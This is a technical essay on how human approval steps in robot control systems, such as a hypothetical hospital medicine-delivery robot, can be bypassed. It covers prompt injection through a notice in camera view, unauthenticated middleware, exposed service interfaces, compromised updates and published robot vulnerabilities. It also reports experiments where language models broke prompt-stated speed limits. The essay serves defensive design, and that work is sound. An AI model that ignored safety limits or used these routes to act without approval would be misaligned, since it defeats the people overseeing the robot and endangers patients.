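# Bypassing human confirmation in robot control infrastructure

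## How a robot turns a request into motion, and where a person confirms it

Some robots need a person's approval before they carry out certain actions. For example, a technician may have to turn a key before an industrial arm can run at full speed with its guards open, or a worker may have to click a button before an arm controlled by a language model picks something up. The confirmation step is the point at which the person must approve the action. The gate is the component that holds back the command until there is a valid approval. Bypassing human confirmation means getting the robot to act without a valid approval, either by using a route that avoids the gate or by altering the gate or feeding it false information.

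The AI model is only one part of the system that turns a request into arm movement. The rest consists of ordinary programs, networks, user accounts and motor electronics. Someone who controls one of those parts can sometimes move the arm even while the model works as intended.

A hypothetical hospital delivery robot has a wheeled base and one arm, and carries medicines from a locked cabinet to the beds on a ward. The arm may open the cabinet only after a nurse approves on a tablet. The robot's parts closely resemble those of published research systems.

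### From the tablet to the motors

The nurse types "bring the antibiotics for bed 12" on the tablet, which is the operator interface. The text goes over the ward's wireless network to the planner, the component that turns a request into a sequence of robot actions. In this robot the planner is a language model, and it produces a plan such as "drive to the cabinet, open the second drawer, take the box, drive to bed 12."

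*A Conversational Framework for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation with Distributed Generative AI models* (Ghasemzadeh Kakroudi and Pieters, 2026) describes a working arm of this kind, a seven-jointed Franka FR3 that takes typed requests from a web dashboard. The language model only sorts each request into an action type (pick, place, hand over, go home) and extracts the object and the destination. A second model reads camera images and returns the pixel at the centre of the object. A program called the coordinator then looks up the distance at that pixel, taking the median over a five-by-five patch, and uses a stored calibration to convert the pixel and distance into a point in the robot's own coordinates. If the hospital robot works the same way, the nurse sees a drawer marked in a picture, while the arm receives the three coordinates calculated from it.

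Action software then works out how the joints should move to reach the point. Ghasemzadeh Kakroudi and Pieters use an open-source package called MoveIt 2 for this. Action software often checks what it receives, but the checks tend to concern what is physically possible. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), a layer called Agent2Act takes several candidate targets from a language model, discards those that the arm cannot reach or that break the format, and executes the best of the rest. If none remain, it sends the reasons back to the model for another try. Neither check tests whether the action is permitted, so a correctly formatted target on a locked medicine drawer would pass if the arm could reach it.

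All these programs run separately, often on different computers, and the middleware carries messages between them. A common example is ROS 2, which usually runs over the DDS messaging standard. A program in ROS 2, called a node, publishes messages on a named channel, and every node subscribed to that channel receives them. Ghasemzadeh Kakroudi and Pieters put language, vision, coordination and motion in four kinds of node, with the language model on a small computer and the vision model on a workstation. They consider it an advantage that an engineer can swap or move one node without redesigning the others. But the motion node acts on the messages it receives, and it has no way to check which program sent them unless somebody has configured the middleware to authenticate senders.

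The controller is the computer that turns planned motion into motor commands, many times a second. Motor drives, which are power electronics, turn those commands into current. Control loops for robot limbs often run in under ten milliseconds, while in the default setup of the Franka arm, the language model took 5.5 seconds per request on average and the vision model 9.6 seconds. Some designs call the model again after each short action, but in all these layered designs, the software below the planner can move the arm without any language model running.

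A safety-rated circuit sits beside the chain and is separate from it. The manufacturer builds the circuit's protective functions and certifies them to a stated reliability against faults. Universal Robots' *ProfiSafe Technical Guide for e-Series* lists signals that a safety PLC, a small industrial computer for protective functions, can send to the company's arms. They include an emergency stop, a safeguard stop, a reduced mode with its own safety limits, and the choice between manual and automatic operation. These signals do not depend on the planner's output. They can halt or restrict the arm, but none of them identifies a drawer. The hospital robot's emergency stop would help against a runaway arm, but the hardware enforces the nurse's approval only if the designers connect that approval to the emergency stop or to the cabinet's lock.

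Researchers divide this stack in several ways. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, use four layers:

- physical interaction (sensors, motors, power)
- system and middleware
- algorithm and decision, where the planner belongs
- cloud, edge and data, which includes software updates

They point out that the more familiar division into perception, planning and control follows the task well but leaves out the cloud and the life cycle of data. The account of the nurse's request so far leaves them out too. The request didn't pass through an update server, but an update server can replace every program that handled it.

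### Telling the model to ask, and withholding the command

In the robot arm that Ghasemzadeh Kakroudi and Pieters built, the coordinator shows the operator the interpreted action and the target, and forwards the motion command only after the operator approves. They call this the main safety barrier, and their results show why they want one. They ran each of four pairings of language and vision model 45 times; the best pairing completed all 45 tasks and the worst completed none. The runs don't show whether a command could reach the motion node without going through the coordinator, because each run began with an ordinary typed request.

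A simpler design has no gate to hold a command until a person confirms it. Instead, the developer writes a rule into the model's prompt telling it to always ask the nurse before opening the cabinet. The model will usually comply, and in a demonstration the two designs look identical, since in both the tablet shows a question and the robot waits. If the model fails to ask, a gate would still hold the command, but with only the prompt rule, nothing would stop it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, observe that developers often put approval conditions inside prompts, agent loops or improvised controller logic, where they are hard to audit or to carry over to another robot.

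*ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models obey safety limits stated in their prompt. It connected four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to a small wheeled robot. Every model received the same prompt, which listed the limits, including a top speed of one metre per second, and told the model to obey them. When given provocative commands such as "Maximum speed, no limits", models still proposed actions that broke the limits, and the most prone did so up to 4.8 times as often as the least prone. A validator outside the model checked each proposed action and blocked those that broke the limits.

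That validator applied fixed rules and involved no human, so the experiment bears on confirmation only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, because a model that sometimes ignores a speed limit in its prompt will presumably sometimes ignore an instruction to ask the nurse. Cardenas and colleagues limit their guarantee to commands that ROSClaw mediates. Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass their approval layer, but the proof assumes that the robot accepts commands from nowhere else. Whether a real robot meets that condition, known as complete mediation, depends on its wiring and software, and their experiments ran in simulation.

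*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) recommends that the decision to act also be made inside the vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and an instruction directly to motion. The model would generate a statement of what the robot is about to do and whether to start now, so that an investigator can trace each action to a decision. This would help when a model starts moving the robot without being asked, but it does not address motion commands that come from outside the model.

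A gate also needs a definite action to hold for approval. The arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) turns model output into a symbolic plan before any motion begins, so software can check the plan and a person can intervene. The nurse can judge a line such as "open drawer 2, remove one box," but not a stream of joint angles.

### The forms that confirmation takes

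The tablet is one of several arrangements in use, which differ in what the person approves and which component enforces the approval.

| Form | What the person does | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Software approval | Approves a displayed action on a screen | A program: the coordinator, or another gate in software |
| Local or remote control | Chooses whether the arm obeys its own panel or outside computers | The arm's controller |
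| Key switch | Selects an operating mode and removes the key | The controller and its safety-rated mode selection |
| Enabling device | Holds a hand switch in its middle position while the arm moves | The safety-rated circuit, which stops motion on release |
| Surgeon's foot pedal | Presses a pedal to let an instrument move or deliver energy | A circuit or a program, depending on the design |

Only software approval applies to a particular action. The nurse approves a specific drawer for a specific patient, whereas a person who turns a key or squeezes a switch permits whatever motion the arm is next commanded to make. Hardware confirmation is harder to fake over a network, but it reveals less about what the person intended.

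On a Universal Robots arm, the choice between local and remote control determines whether the teach pendant, a hand-held control panel, or an outside program can start motion. ROS's *Operation modes*, part of the documentation for driving these arms from ROS 2, explains that the pendant is the single point of control in local mode, while in remote mode it locks and cannot start any motion. The robot's own control system enforces this. Universal Robots' *Socket is read-only when the robot is in local (Teach pendant) control* covers the error that an outside program triggers by trying to send commands in local mode. In a thread that faljse began on the manufacturer's forum, a user reports that a network connection keeps the mode that applied when it opened. In that case the error was harmless, because the arm refused commands it should have accepted. A tester would also want to check whether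 a connection opened in remote mode can still send commands after the arm is switched to local.

The hospital robot is normally under remote control because the planner's commands always arrive from another computer, so the choice of mode cannot substitute for the nurse's approval. The ROS documentation also describes a setup in which a person presses "play" on the pendant and the arm then runs whatever code the ROS driver supplies, so the person approves everything that follows with one press. If the arm is in remote mode, software can load and start the program over the network, using a message instead of a button press.

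Key switches and enabling devices come from factory practice. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, sets conditions for a mode in which an arm is tested at full operating speed and safeguards may be open. The selector needs a separate position for that mode, and the person must use a hold-to-run control together with an enabling device. In automatic mode, the safeguards must be closed or effective. An Epson manual hosted on ManualsOnline instructs the operator to switch the pendant to teaching mode, remove the key and carry it into the guarded area. While the operator has the key, nobody outside can use it to put the robot back into automatic mode.

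Either hardware or software could enforce the foot pedal's confirmation. If lifting the foot opens a circuit and cuts power to the instrument, the circuit enforces it. If the surgeon's console and the robot are separate computers and the console sends the pedal's position to the robot in a message, the program that reads the message enforces it, as with the nurse's tablet.

Vendors may describe features as human oversight even when they are not confirmation steps. Qin and colleagues list five modes of human authority. Two hold a command back for approval, one before every action and the other only in high-risk situations. The other three let a person interrupt the robot, take over from it, or review what it did. These three are useful, but under any of them the robot can open the cabinet before the nurse looks up.

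### Attacks on the model and attacks on the infrastructure

An attack on the model makes the model itself produce a harmful output. Suppose someone tapes a notice to the medicine cabinet saying that the pharmacy has approved all openings for today. The robot's camera captures the text, and the planner treats it as an instruction and produces a plan with no request for approval. The drawer then opens if the only safeguard was a line in the prompt, but a gate outside the model that keeps its own record of the nurse's approvals would hold the command until the nurse approves it.

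An infrastructure attack targets the software, networks, accounts or hardware around the model, and can work without sending the model any input. Suppose someone with a laptop on the ward's network sends the motion node the message that the coordinator would have sent after an approval. The planner receives nothing, so its ability to refuse bad requests makes no difference, and the tablet shows no question. Whether the drawer opens depends on whether the motion node, or the middleware beneath it, checks where the message came from.

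Both kinds of attack have precedents. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on robots that run on large AI models, cites work by Robey and others, who manipulated the language models controlling a wheeled robot and a four-legged one into harmful behaviour. For the surrounding systems, it cites a trojanized copy of SROS2, the security tools for ROS 2. The survey classifies attacks by where they enter rather than where the harm appears, which is sensible because nearly all of them cause harm through the same motors. The categories do overlap in practice. A compromised cloud service, for example, can feed false information to a sound model, so that the attack enters through the infrastructure but does its damage through the model's decisions.

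### Where an attacker can stand

*ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) rates threats on five scales, such as damage and ease of exploitation, with up to three points each, so the worst possible score is 15. The scores are judgements, and the document is a draft last revised in January 2021, but it is still a useful guide to how attackers can get in.

The most obvious position for an attacker is on a nearby network or radio link, such as the ward's Wi-Fi or a Bluetooth connection meant for setting up the robot. Moulard and colleagues give the full 15 points to an attacker who writes to an internal communication channel without authorization. They give 10 to one who hijacks the robot's long-range link, which they consider harder. The attacker may not need to be nearby. *SoK*, a survey of security in humanoid robots (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), cites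 a study by DeMarinis and others that found over 100 ROS systems exposed on the public internet, where anyone who could connect could control them. That study concerned control of robots in general. It follows that a confirmation step would give no protection if the exposed channel led directly to the motors.

An attacker may already be on the robot's own computer, through a maintenance login, a malicious component or a physical port. Moulard and colleagues assign 15 points to unauthorized configuration changes and 14 to a malicious component. Their example is the file that describes the robot's body, which also stores its joint limits; someone who can write to the file system can remove those limits. A hospital robot is especially exposed because it spends its day in corridors. Surve and colleagues call such machines "perimeter-less", meaning an intruder can walk up to one without first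 breaking into a secure building.

An attacker who controls the operator's terminal, here the nurse's tablet, may be able to give approvals or change what the nurse sees before she gives one. Surve and colleagues describe an experiment by Quarta and others on the pendant of an ABB industrial arm. The pendant accepted startup software without checking a digital signature, and the researchers used this to install firmware that survived a restart and showed the operator a false picture of the robot's state. They did not forge an approval, but a nurse who relies on a false screen can approve the wrong thing in good faith.

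A vendor that runs delivery robots in many hospitals may well send them jobs from a central cloud service. Moulard and colleagues count cloud services that command a robot automatically among the normal actors in such a system, and they score unauthenticated access to a robot's remote application interface at 11. That score is for a single robot, and a stolen administrator account at the vendor could reach the whole fleet. What an intruder could then do to the confirmation step depends on where that step runs. If it runs in the cloud, the intruder is already in the same system. If it runs on the robot and accepts only the ward's own approvals, a false job from the cloud still has to wait for a nurse's approval.

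The update supply includes the vendor's build systems, its signing keys, and the outside packages that go into each release. Surve and colleagues cite an analysis of how attackers could tamper with a package, inject code during a build, or steal a signing key so that a malicious release passes as legitimate. They infer that the same applies to fleets of humanoids, though they knew of no major public attack on humanoids when they wrote in 2025. The update supply still deserves attention because an update can replace the coordinator, and with it the gate, while the tablet continues to show the nurse approval requests as before.

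## What a confirmation step has to guarantee

Anyone who can bypass the gate, or replace it with an update, can open the medicine cabinet without forging the nurse's approval. Computer scientists faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The computer needed a mechanism that checked every attempt to use a file or device and that no user could avoid or switch off.

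### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, worked with a panel of specialists on the threat from a malicious user who already has a legitimate account and can run programs. Locks and guards around the building don't stop such a person. The panel proposed the reference monitor: the computer checks every reference that a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

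- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists the second requirement as one of eight design principles and calls it complete mediation. Its glossary also defines a "prescript", which is very like a confirmation step, as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, creating an opportunity for human judgment.

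The requirements apply readily to robots, though neither work is about them. In the hospital robot, the protected object is the arm's ability to open the cabinet, and the gate checks each command that would open it.

For Saltzer and Schroeder, always invoking the gate includes invoking it during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, as well as during normal operation. If the hospital robot's motion program starts ten seconds before the gate does, the cabinet is unprotected for those ten seconds. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. A gate that reuses the approval from the last delivery has this fault, which approval binding fixes.

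The mechanism has to be small because a missing check is hard to notice. Nobody tries improper routes in ordinary use, so a ward could run the robot for years without learning that the maintenance page can open the cabinet. Hired attackers may find such a route, but Anderson points out that if they fail, the system's security is unknown. Somebody therefore has to inspect the mechanism itself, and it has to be short enough for them to do so.

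One Honeywell system of the time failed on both counts. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted this restriction while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. A planner built around a large language model is even harder to verify, which is a good reason to keep the gate separate from it. The gate can be a short program that recognises protected actions, checks for a valid approval, and forwards or refuses the command.

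In describing the reference monitor, Anderson assumes that the system has correctly identified its users and that other measures protect the terminals, the communication lines and the premises. If an intruder approves an action on the nurse's tablet, even a gate that works perfectly will forward the command. The gate can guarantee that an approval exists, but other parts of the system have to establish who gave it.

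These ideas are old, but designers have applied them unevenly. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access it needs, had become standard security practice, but that simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive."

### Every path to the motors

Complete mediation is easier to check with a diagram in which each component of the robot is a node. An arrow runs from one node to another if the network permits the first to send the second a command, even if no program currently does. Complete mediation holds if every path from an entry point to the motors contains the gate.

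Mediation is complete exactly when no entry point can reach the motors in the graph once the gate is removed. A computer can check this almost instantly, even for a large robot. Drawing the graph correctly takes much longer, and if the engineers leave out a connection, the check can pass when it should fail. Feng and colleagues list logging services, cloud interfaces, simulation bridges and debugging tools among the programs that one robot may contain, and engineers could overlook a connection through any of them.

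Suppose the hospital robot has six entry points. Spoken requests and requests from the nurse's tablet go to the planner. The fleet manager, which is the vendor's scheduling service, sends routine jobs straight to the motion program because they need no interpretation. A technician's maintenance page sends movements to the controller. Any program connected to the message bus, the robot's internal middleware, can send messages to the motion program or the controller. The update service installs new software on the planner, the motion program and the controller.

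| Entry point | Where it joins the route to the motors | Gate inside the planner | Gate at the controller's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice request | Planner | Covered | Covered |
| Nurse's tablet | Planner | Covered | Covered |
| Fleet manager | Motion program | Missed | Covered |
| Maintenance page | Controller's input | Missed | Covered |
| Message bus | Motion program or controller's input | Missed | Covered |
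| Update service | Any component, including the gate | Missed | Missed |

A gate inside the planner holds back a plan based on a misheard request, but it covers only two entry points. Cardenas and colleagues built a check into ROSClaw at a similar point. It compares each call that the language model makes to the robot's tools with a list of permitted interfaces. In their experiments, the check allowed velocity commands, navigation goals and sensor readings and blocked changes to settings, so the model couldn't escape the speed limit by choosing another command channel. But a separate program that publishes on the message bus makes no tool call, so it doesn't trigger the check.

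If the hospital robot's confirmation gate is moved to the controller's input, it also covers commands from the fleet manager, the maintenance page and the message bus. This works only if the controller has a single input and the maintenance page uses it. If the page runs on the controller itself, its commands start behind the gate, and the gate covers only four command paths.

An engineer can also put a check in the message path between programs. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, did this for ROS 2 actions, which handle long-running tasks such as driving to a point or moving an arm. In a simulated robot with a mobile base and an arm, their monitor allowed the base to drive only when the arm was in a safe configuration. It also rejected new arm movements and gripper openings while the base was driving.

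They did this without modifying the navigation software, the motion planner or the controllers. That makes the monitor easy to add to an existing robot, but the controllers still accept any command that reaches them. Engineers list the programs whose requests should go through the monitor. A program missing from the list would presumably reach the motion software directly, unless the middleware's access rules prevented it. To close this direct path, the engineers must make the controllers refuse commands from anything except the monitor.

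Placing the gate low in the system also makes it harder to match a command to the action the nurse approved, because the command may consist of joint positions by the time it reaches the controller. The gate needs a reliable way to make that match. It should hold the whole movement before the controller starts it, not check every adjustment the controller makes along the way. Qin and colleagues warn that outside checks may introduce unacceptable delay in control loops that run more than once a millisecond.

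Unlike the other five, the update service can change the nodes themselves. If it replaces the controller's software, the new software can move the motors without any command from the gate. If it replaces the gate, every path in the graph still passes through the gate, but the new gate may forward every command. The graph test is valid only if each node behaves as designed, so the nodes must be tamper resistant.

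According to Anderson's report, any program for which the system suspends the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis. The hospital robot's update service must therefore meet the same requirements as the gate. The robot should verify that each release comes from the vendor before installing it, and the ordinary update account should not be able to change the gate or the software below it. Those changes could require a second authorization from the hospital.

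### Why five out of six is not 83% security

Requiring confirmation at five of six entry points gives 83% coverage, but that figure measures security only against someone who picks an entry point at random and tries once. An attacker who knows the robot will use the one without confirmation, so security depends on whether that attacker can reach it.

The planner gate and the controller gate both stop a visitor who can only speak to the robot from reaching the cabinet unchecked. Moving the gate from the planner to the controller's input is still an improvement, because it also stops someone with a laptop on the message bus. Neither gate stops a person who controls the update service. A hospital can't tell from the percentage which of these people a gate stops.

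The score also depends on how the engineers count entry points. If they list the message bus as 20 separate channels, the same robot has 25 entry points and the score rises to 96%. The score also weights the update service and the maintenance page equally, although one compromised update service might reach every robot the vendor has sold.

A percentage makes sense for accidents. If the hospital knew how often mistaken commands arrived by each route, it could estimate what share the gate would catch. For deliberate attacks, it is more useful to list each entry point the gate doesn't cover and the access a person would need to use it.

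### A governance layer tested in simulation

Qin and colleagues designed one of the more complete gates outside the model. The planner, which they call the embodied agent, can only propose actions. Each of the robot's skills, such as grasping, has a description of its permissions, its risk, the environments where it may run and whether the robot can undo it. A separate governance layer uses these descriptions to determine whether a proposed action goes ahead.

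The layer first checks whether the robot may use the skill at all in its current setting. A policy check then allows the request, changes it, denies it or passes it to a person. For example, the policy might permit a grasp near people but reduce the force and speed. Once the movement starts, other parts of the layer monitor for violations, handle recovery and keep a log.

The first proposition is that no request bypasses these checks. The proof is by contradiction. A request that reached the robot without passing the checks would need another channel, but the proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only from the governance layer. The argument is valid, but this premise already contains nearly all of the conclusion. The premise is false for the hospital robot if the maintenance page or another program on the message bus can command the motors directly.

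Qin and colleagues also checked the claim against 240,000 decision logs and found that, under their design, no request had reached the robot without passing both checks. But the logs come from the governance layer itself, so a command that bypassed the layer would presumably not appear in them.

The main test ran 1,000 randomized trials with a simulated arm on a mobile base. About half contained an unauthorized request, such as one that lacked a permission or aimed at a forbidden zone. The layer blocked 490 of these and let 17 through, and it refused none of the 493 legitimate requests. The 17 errors involved rules that depend on context, for example when the agent used a registered skill outside its permitted environment. The layer checked these requests but made the wrong decision. Complete mediation therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, and each extra rule about context makes the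 policy harder to verify.

In a separate test of human approval, the agent requested medium-risk and high-risk skills, with and without approval, in simulated settings shared with people. The layer blocked all unapproved high-risk requests when the human override interface was in place, and none when it was removed. No person took part. The simulation drew the approvals at random, and Qin and colleagues say that they tested the interface's mechanism, not human judgment. The result could hardly have been different, since no other component checked for approval, but it does confirm that the interface worked as intended and that nothing else in the layer would have caught the requests.

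None of the reported trials tested a route around the governance layer. In the trials of the full design, every unauthorized request came from the agent and went to the layer. One comparison condition let the agent command the robot directly, but it had no governance layer, so it couldn't show whether a command can get past a working one. A simple experiment could test this by leaving the layer running, withholding approval, sending a movement command from another program, and checking whether the simulated arm moves.

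Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, ran tests of this kind on software agents that send emails and change files. In Faramesh, the program that carries out an action accepts it only with a signed permission from the gate. Fatmi tried calling the tools directly and reaching them through other software, and reports that no attempt succeeded. The paper comes from the company that makes the system, and its overall coverage figure doesn't obviously agree with this result. The experiment is still a good model for tests on robots.

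A better planning model couldn't replace a separate gate at four of the six entry points, because their commands never reach the model. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, acknowledges that the case for an independent authorization layer would weaken if a model's own confidence or semantic guardrails reliably prevented bad physical actions across many robots. Such evidence would matter only for the other two entry points, the voice request and the tablet.

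### When no approval can arrive

A command may be waiting without valid approval because the nurse is busy with a patient, the ward's Wi-Fi has failed, or the gate has crashed. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the gate should refuse the command, because a system should grant access only when it finds a reason to permit it. One reason they give is that wrongful refusals are easier to detect. A nurse will complain that afternoon if the gate wrongly keeps the cabinet shut, but may never notice that it opened the cabinet when it shouldn't have.

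Qin and colleagues also designed their system to refuse actions if its governance layer crashes or stops responding. Fatmi reports that *Faramesh* denied or deferred the action in all 200 tests with a timeout or a kill switch.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando explain that a monitor must answer a forbidden request with a rejection, because if it simply discards the request, the program that sent it will keep waiting for an answer. If the robot has already accepted the task, the monitor must send a cancellation to stop the task, because blocking the robot's progress reports only hides the movement from the program that asked for it.

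Even a cancellation can leave the robot in a bad position. If the Wi-Fi fails after the nurse has approved the delivery, cancelling may leave the arm holding a box in front of an open drawer. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, attempts to return the robot to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3% of the time, partly because some skills can't be reversed. The designers of the hospital robot should decide in advance how an approved action ends when the connection drops. Finishing the movement and closing the drawer may be safer than stopping partway.

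The gate should never refuse a stop command by default. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave in an emergency. The gate should likewise hold back the command to open the cabinet but let a stop command through immediately.

Queues can break this rule by accident. The monitor that Paltrinieri and Ferrando built waits for a verdict on each message, and all its channels share a single connection, so one exchange can delay another. The delay is small when a program gives the verdict. If the monitor waited for a nurse instead, a request to cancel another movement could be held up until she answered. A gate for human approval should record the request as pending and free the connection, and the emergency stop should not depend on the gate.

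The main drawback of refusing by default is that a network failure makes the delivery fail, and a late antibiotic can harm a patient. An attacker who can't open the cabinet can also keep the robot from opening it by jamming the ward's Wi-Fi. Saltzer and Schroeder count this as a security violation in its own right, "unauthorized denial of use."

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that refusing by default may itself cause failures in time-critical work, but they give no measurements of this, so the effect on a real ward is unclear. They counted no wrongful refusals in a simulation with a clear boundary between permitted and forbidden requests, but they expect some in practice. Almost all the delay would come from waiting for the nurse, since their checks took less than a microsecond in nearly every case and they estimate that messages between ROS 2 programs would add 100 to 500 microseconds per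 call.

The hospital can reduce delays without weakening the confirmation step. A second nurse could have authority to approve, or the robot could carry its own approval panel that works without Wi-Fi. Staff could also keep a key and open the cabinet by hand, which adds no new way to command the robot because the robot doesn't move. A software setting that turns off confirmation during a network failure would be much worse, because an attacker could then open the cabinet by causing the failure.

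## Command paths around the confirmation step, and changes to the step itself

Security researchers have found vulnerabilities in commercial robots that could allow either kind of bypass. Some let a command reach the motors without going through the confirmation step, and others give an outsider enough control of the robot's computer to change or remove that step.

Vendors and public agencies publish the findings as advisories, which give each flaw a public identifier (a CVE number) and usually a severity score from 0 to 10 (a CVSS score). These advisories show that an outsider could command a robot or run programs on its computer. None describes an attack on a robot that was waiting for a person's approval, so any effect on confirmation has to be inferred, though the inference often takes few steps.

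### Interfaces that accept commands from anyone who can reach them

Most robots have service interfaces, such as a maintenance page or a connection for a phone app. Designers sometimes leave out the login because they assume only staff can reach the interface.

*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, published in July 2026 by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in this four-legged robot. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch its cameras, steer it, and send operating commands, including the emergency stop. The flaw, CVE-2026-12989, affects version 5.5.0 of the robot's app and has a severity score of 8.7.

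The designers presumably relied on the Wi-Fi password to keep strangers out. But INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had already described two ways around that password in an earlier version, 0.27.2. Researchers found the Wi-Fi credentials inside the app, and anyone who plugged a device into one of the robot's external network sockets could join its network without them. INCIBE reported no fix for either set of flaws.

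If the hospital robot's maintenance page had the same weakness, a visitor who got onto the robot's Wi-Fi could move the arm to the cabinet and open it.

The maintenance page should require a login and also send its commands through the confirmation step. A login only identifies the technician, so someone with a valid or stolen account could still open the cabinet without the nurse's approval.

A valid credential can also give access to more machines than it should. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports on Shark robot vacuums, each of which identified itself to a cloud service with its own digital certificate. A researcher took the certificate from one vacuum and used it to control a second one that he had also bought. The service could tell which vacuum the certificate belonged to, but didn't limit its use to that vacuum. The manufacturer corrected the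 permissions in July 2026. A hospital with several delivery robots should test whether one robot's credentials can command another.

The hospital should switch off any interface that nobody uses. This takes little effort and removes the route, but someone may switch the interface back on for a repair and forget to switch it off, or an update may restore the factory settings. The hospital therefore needs to check the setting after every repair and update.

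Attackers could exploit a large share of published robot flaws without logging in. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a database that the Robotic Hacking Community opened in December 2026 holds 255 records specific to robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of these flaws, or 65.5%, over a network with no login and no action by the user. This share doesn't estimate how many robots on sale can be attacked this way, because it counts published flaws rather than robots, and researchers may look first at whatever they can reach over a network.

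### Bridges from an outside network to the middleware

Designers who leave the message bus without authentication assume that only the robot's own programs can reach it. A bridge, a program that converts messages from another network into messages on the bus, makes that assumption false. Engineers build bridges for good reasons, such as letting a phone app show the battery level.

The G1 EDU, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, had a bridge that connected the local network to DDS without authenticating users. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists this as one of three weaknesses that together let someone on the same local network run commands as root, the account with full control of a Linux computer. The researcher Olivier Laflamme published the flaw in August 2026. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced his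 findings on four robots, and that the affected computer controls the motors as well as the camera and speakers.

Even without the other two weaknesses, a bridge like this would connect a visitor's laptop to the hospital robot's message bus, which a confirmation step inside the planner doesn't cover.

A safer bridge authenticates each user and passes only a short list of message types. The hospital's bridge might let out only battery readings and let in only delivery requests. Engineers have to exclude administrative messages as well as movement commands, because a message that restarts a program or changes a setting can be as useful to an attacker as one that moves a joint. They also need to review the list whenever somebody adds a feature to the app.

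Some middleware is reachable without any bridge. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites work by the security company Alias Robotics that found more than 643 DDS services open to the public internet in 34 countries. This is not a count of exposed robots, because DDS also runs in other systems.

### What ROS 2 security protects, and where it falls short

The first version of ROS was a tool for building prototypes quickly, and *SROS2* (2022) acknowledges that security was not a priority. ROS 2 inherited optional security features from DDS, and the SROS2 tools help engineers use them. INCIBE found that the Vision 60 runs ROS 2 without authentication by default, so anyone who got onto its network could read all its data. Anyone on an unprotected ROS 2 network can generally send messages too.

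When security is switched on, each program has a private key and a certificate signed by the robot's owner or manufacturer. Before two programs exchange data, each checks the other's certificate. A signed permissions file lists the channels a program may publish on or subscribe to. The middleware can also encrypt messages and detect changes made to them in transit. The DDS security standard also covers event logging and data labelling.

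The hospital's engineers could use these features to protect the confirmation step by giving only the gate permission to publish on the channel that carries movement commands. The motion program would then ignore messages from a laptop, because the laptop has no certificate, and from the planner, because the planner has no permission for that channel. This would prevent commands from bypassing the gate over the message bus, provided the controller accepts no commands from outside ROS 2.

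ROS 2 security lets the gate publish any movement on its permitted channel and can't check whether a nurse approved it. If the engineers give the planner and the gate the same certificate to save effort, the middleware gives both the same permissions, and the planner can bypass the gate and send movements directly.

Published analyses have also found faults in the security features themselves. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* cites a 2022 study by Deng and others that found three design flaws in SROS2 that let a program keep access it should no longer have. One is in discovery, the stage at which programs find each other on the network. If a contractor's diagnostic program once had permission to move the hospital robot's arm, deleting that permission may not be enough to stop it. The engineers should then try to move the arm with the old program and confirm that the robot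 rejects the command.

DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019), in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, examined what happens when an attacker is already on the robot's computer. DDS security assumes that the operating system is secure and does not keep checking that it is. They exploited that assumption by using a program that spied on the encryption library and by altering the file that specifies where DDS security finds its sensitive data. Encryption between programs gives little protection against an attacker who can interfere with the computer they run on.

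The tools that create the credentials are another weak point. According to the quadruped survey, the trojanized copy of SROS2 that Gong and colleagues class as a supply-chain risk could steal credentials while an engineer was creating them. The attacker could then impersonate a program on a network that seemed secure. If the stolen credentials belonged to the gate, the motion program would accept the attacker's commands as if they came from the gate. The survey also cites about 15 significant vulnerabilities that Alias Robotics documented in the underlying DDS software.

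Security also slows communication. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (Kim, 2018) measures how much speed wired and wireless networks lose with DDS security and with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts all traffic between two points. Kim warns that a poor configuration can greatly reduce performance and still fail to protect the system. The measurements are old, but concern about performance probably explains why some robots ship with security off. The slowdown should be small for confirmation, since movement requests contain far less data than camera images.

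Despite these faults, ROS 2 is much safer with its security on. Most of the attacks above require a program on the robot, a stolen credential or access that somebody once granted, whereas without security a connection to the network may be enough.

### Control of the robot's computer

The confirmation step is a program, and a person with administrator access to its computer can stop, edit or replace it. Designers assume that only the vendor and a few technicians will have this access. In several robots, an ordinary interface accidentally provided it.

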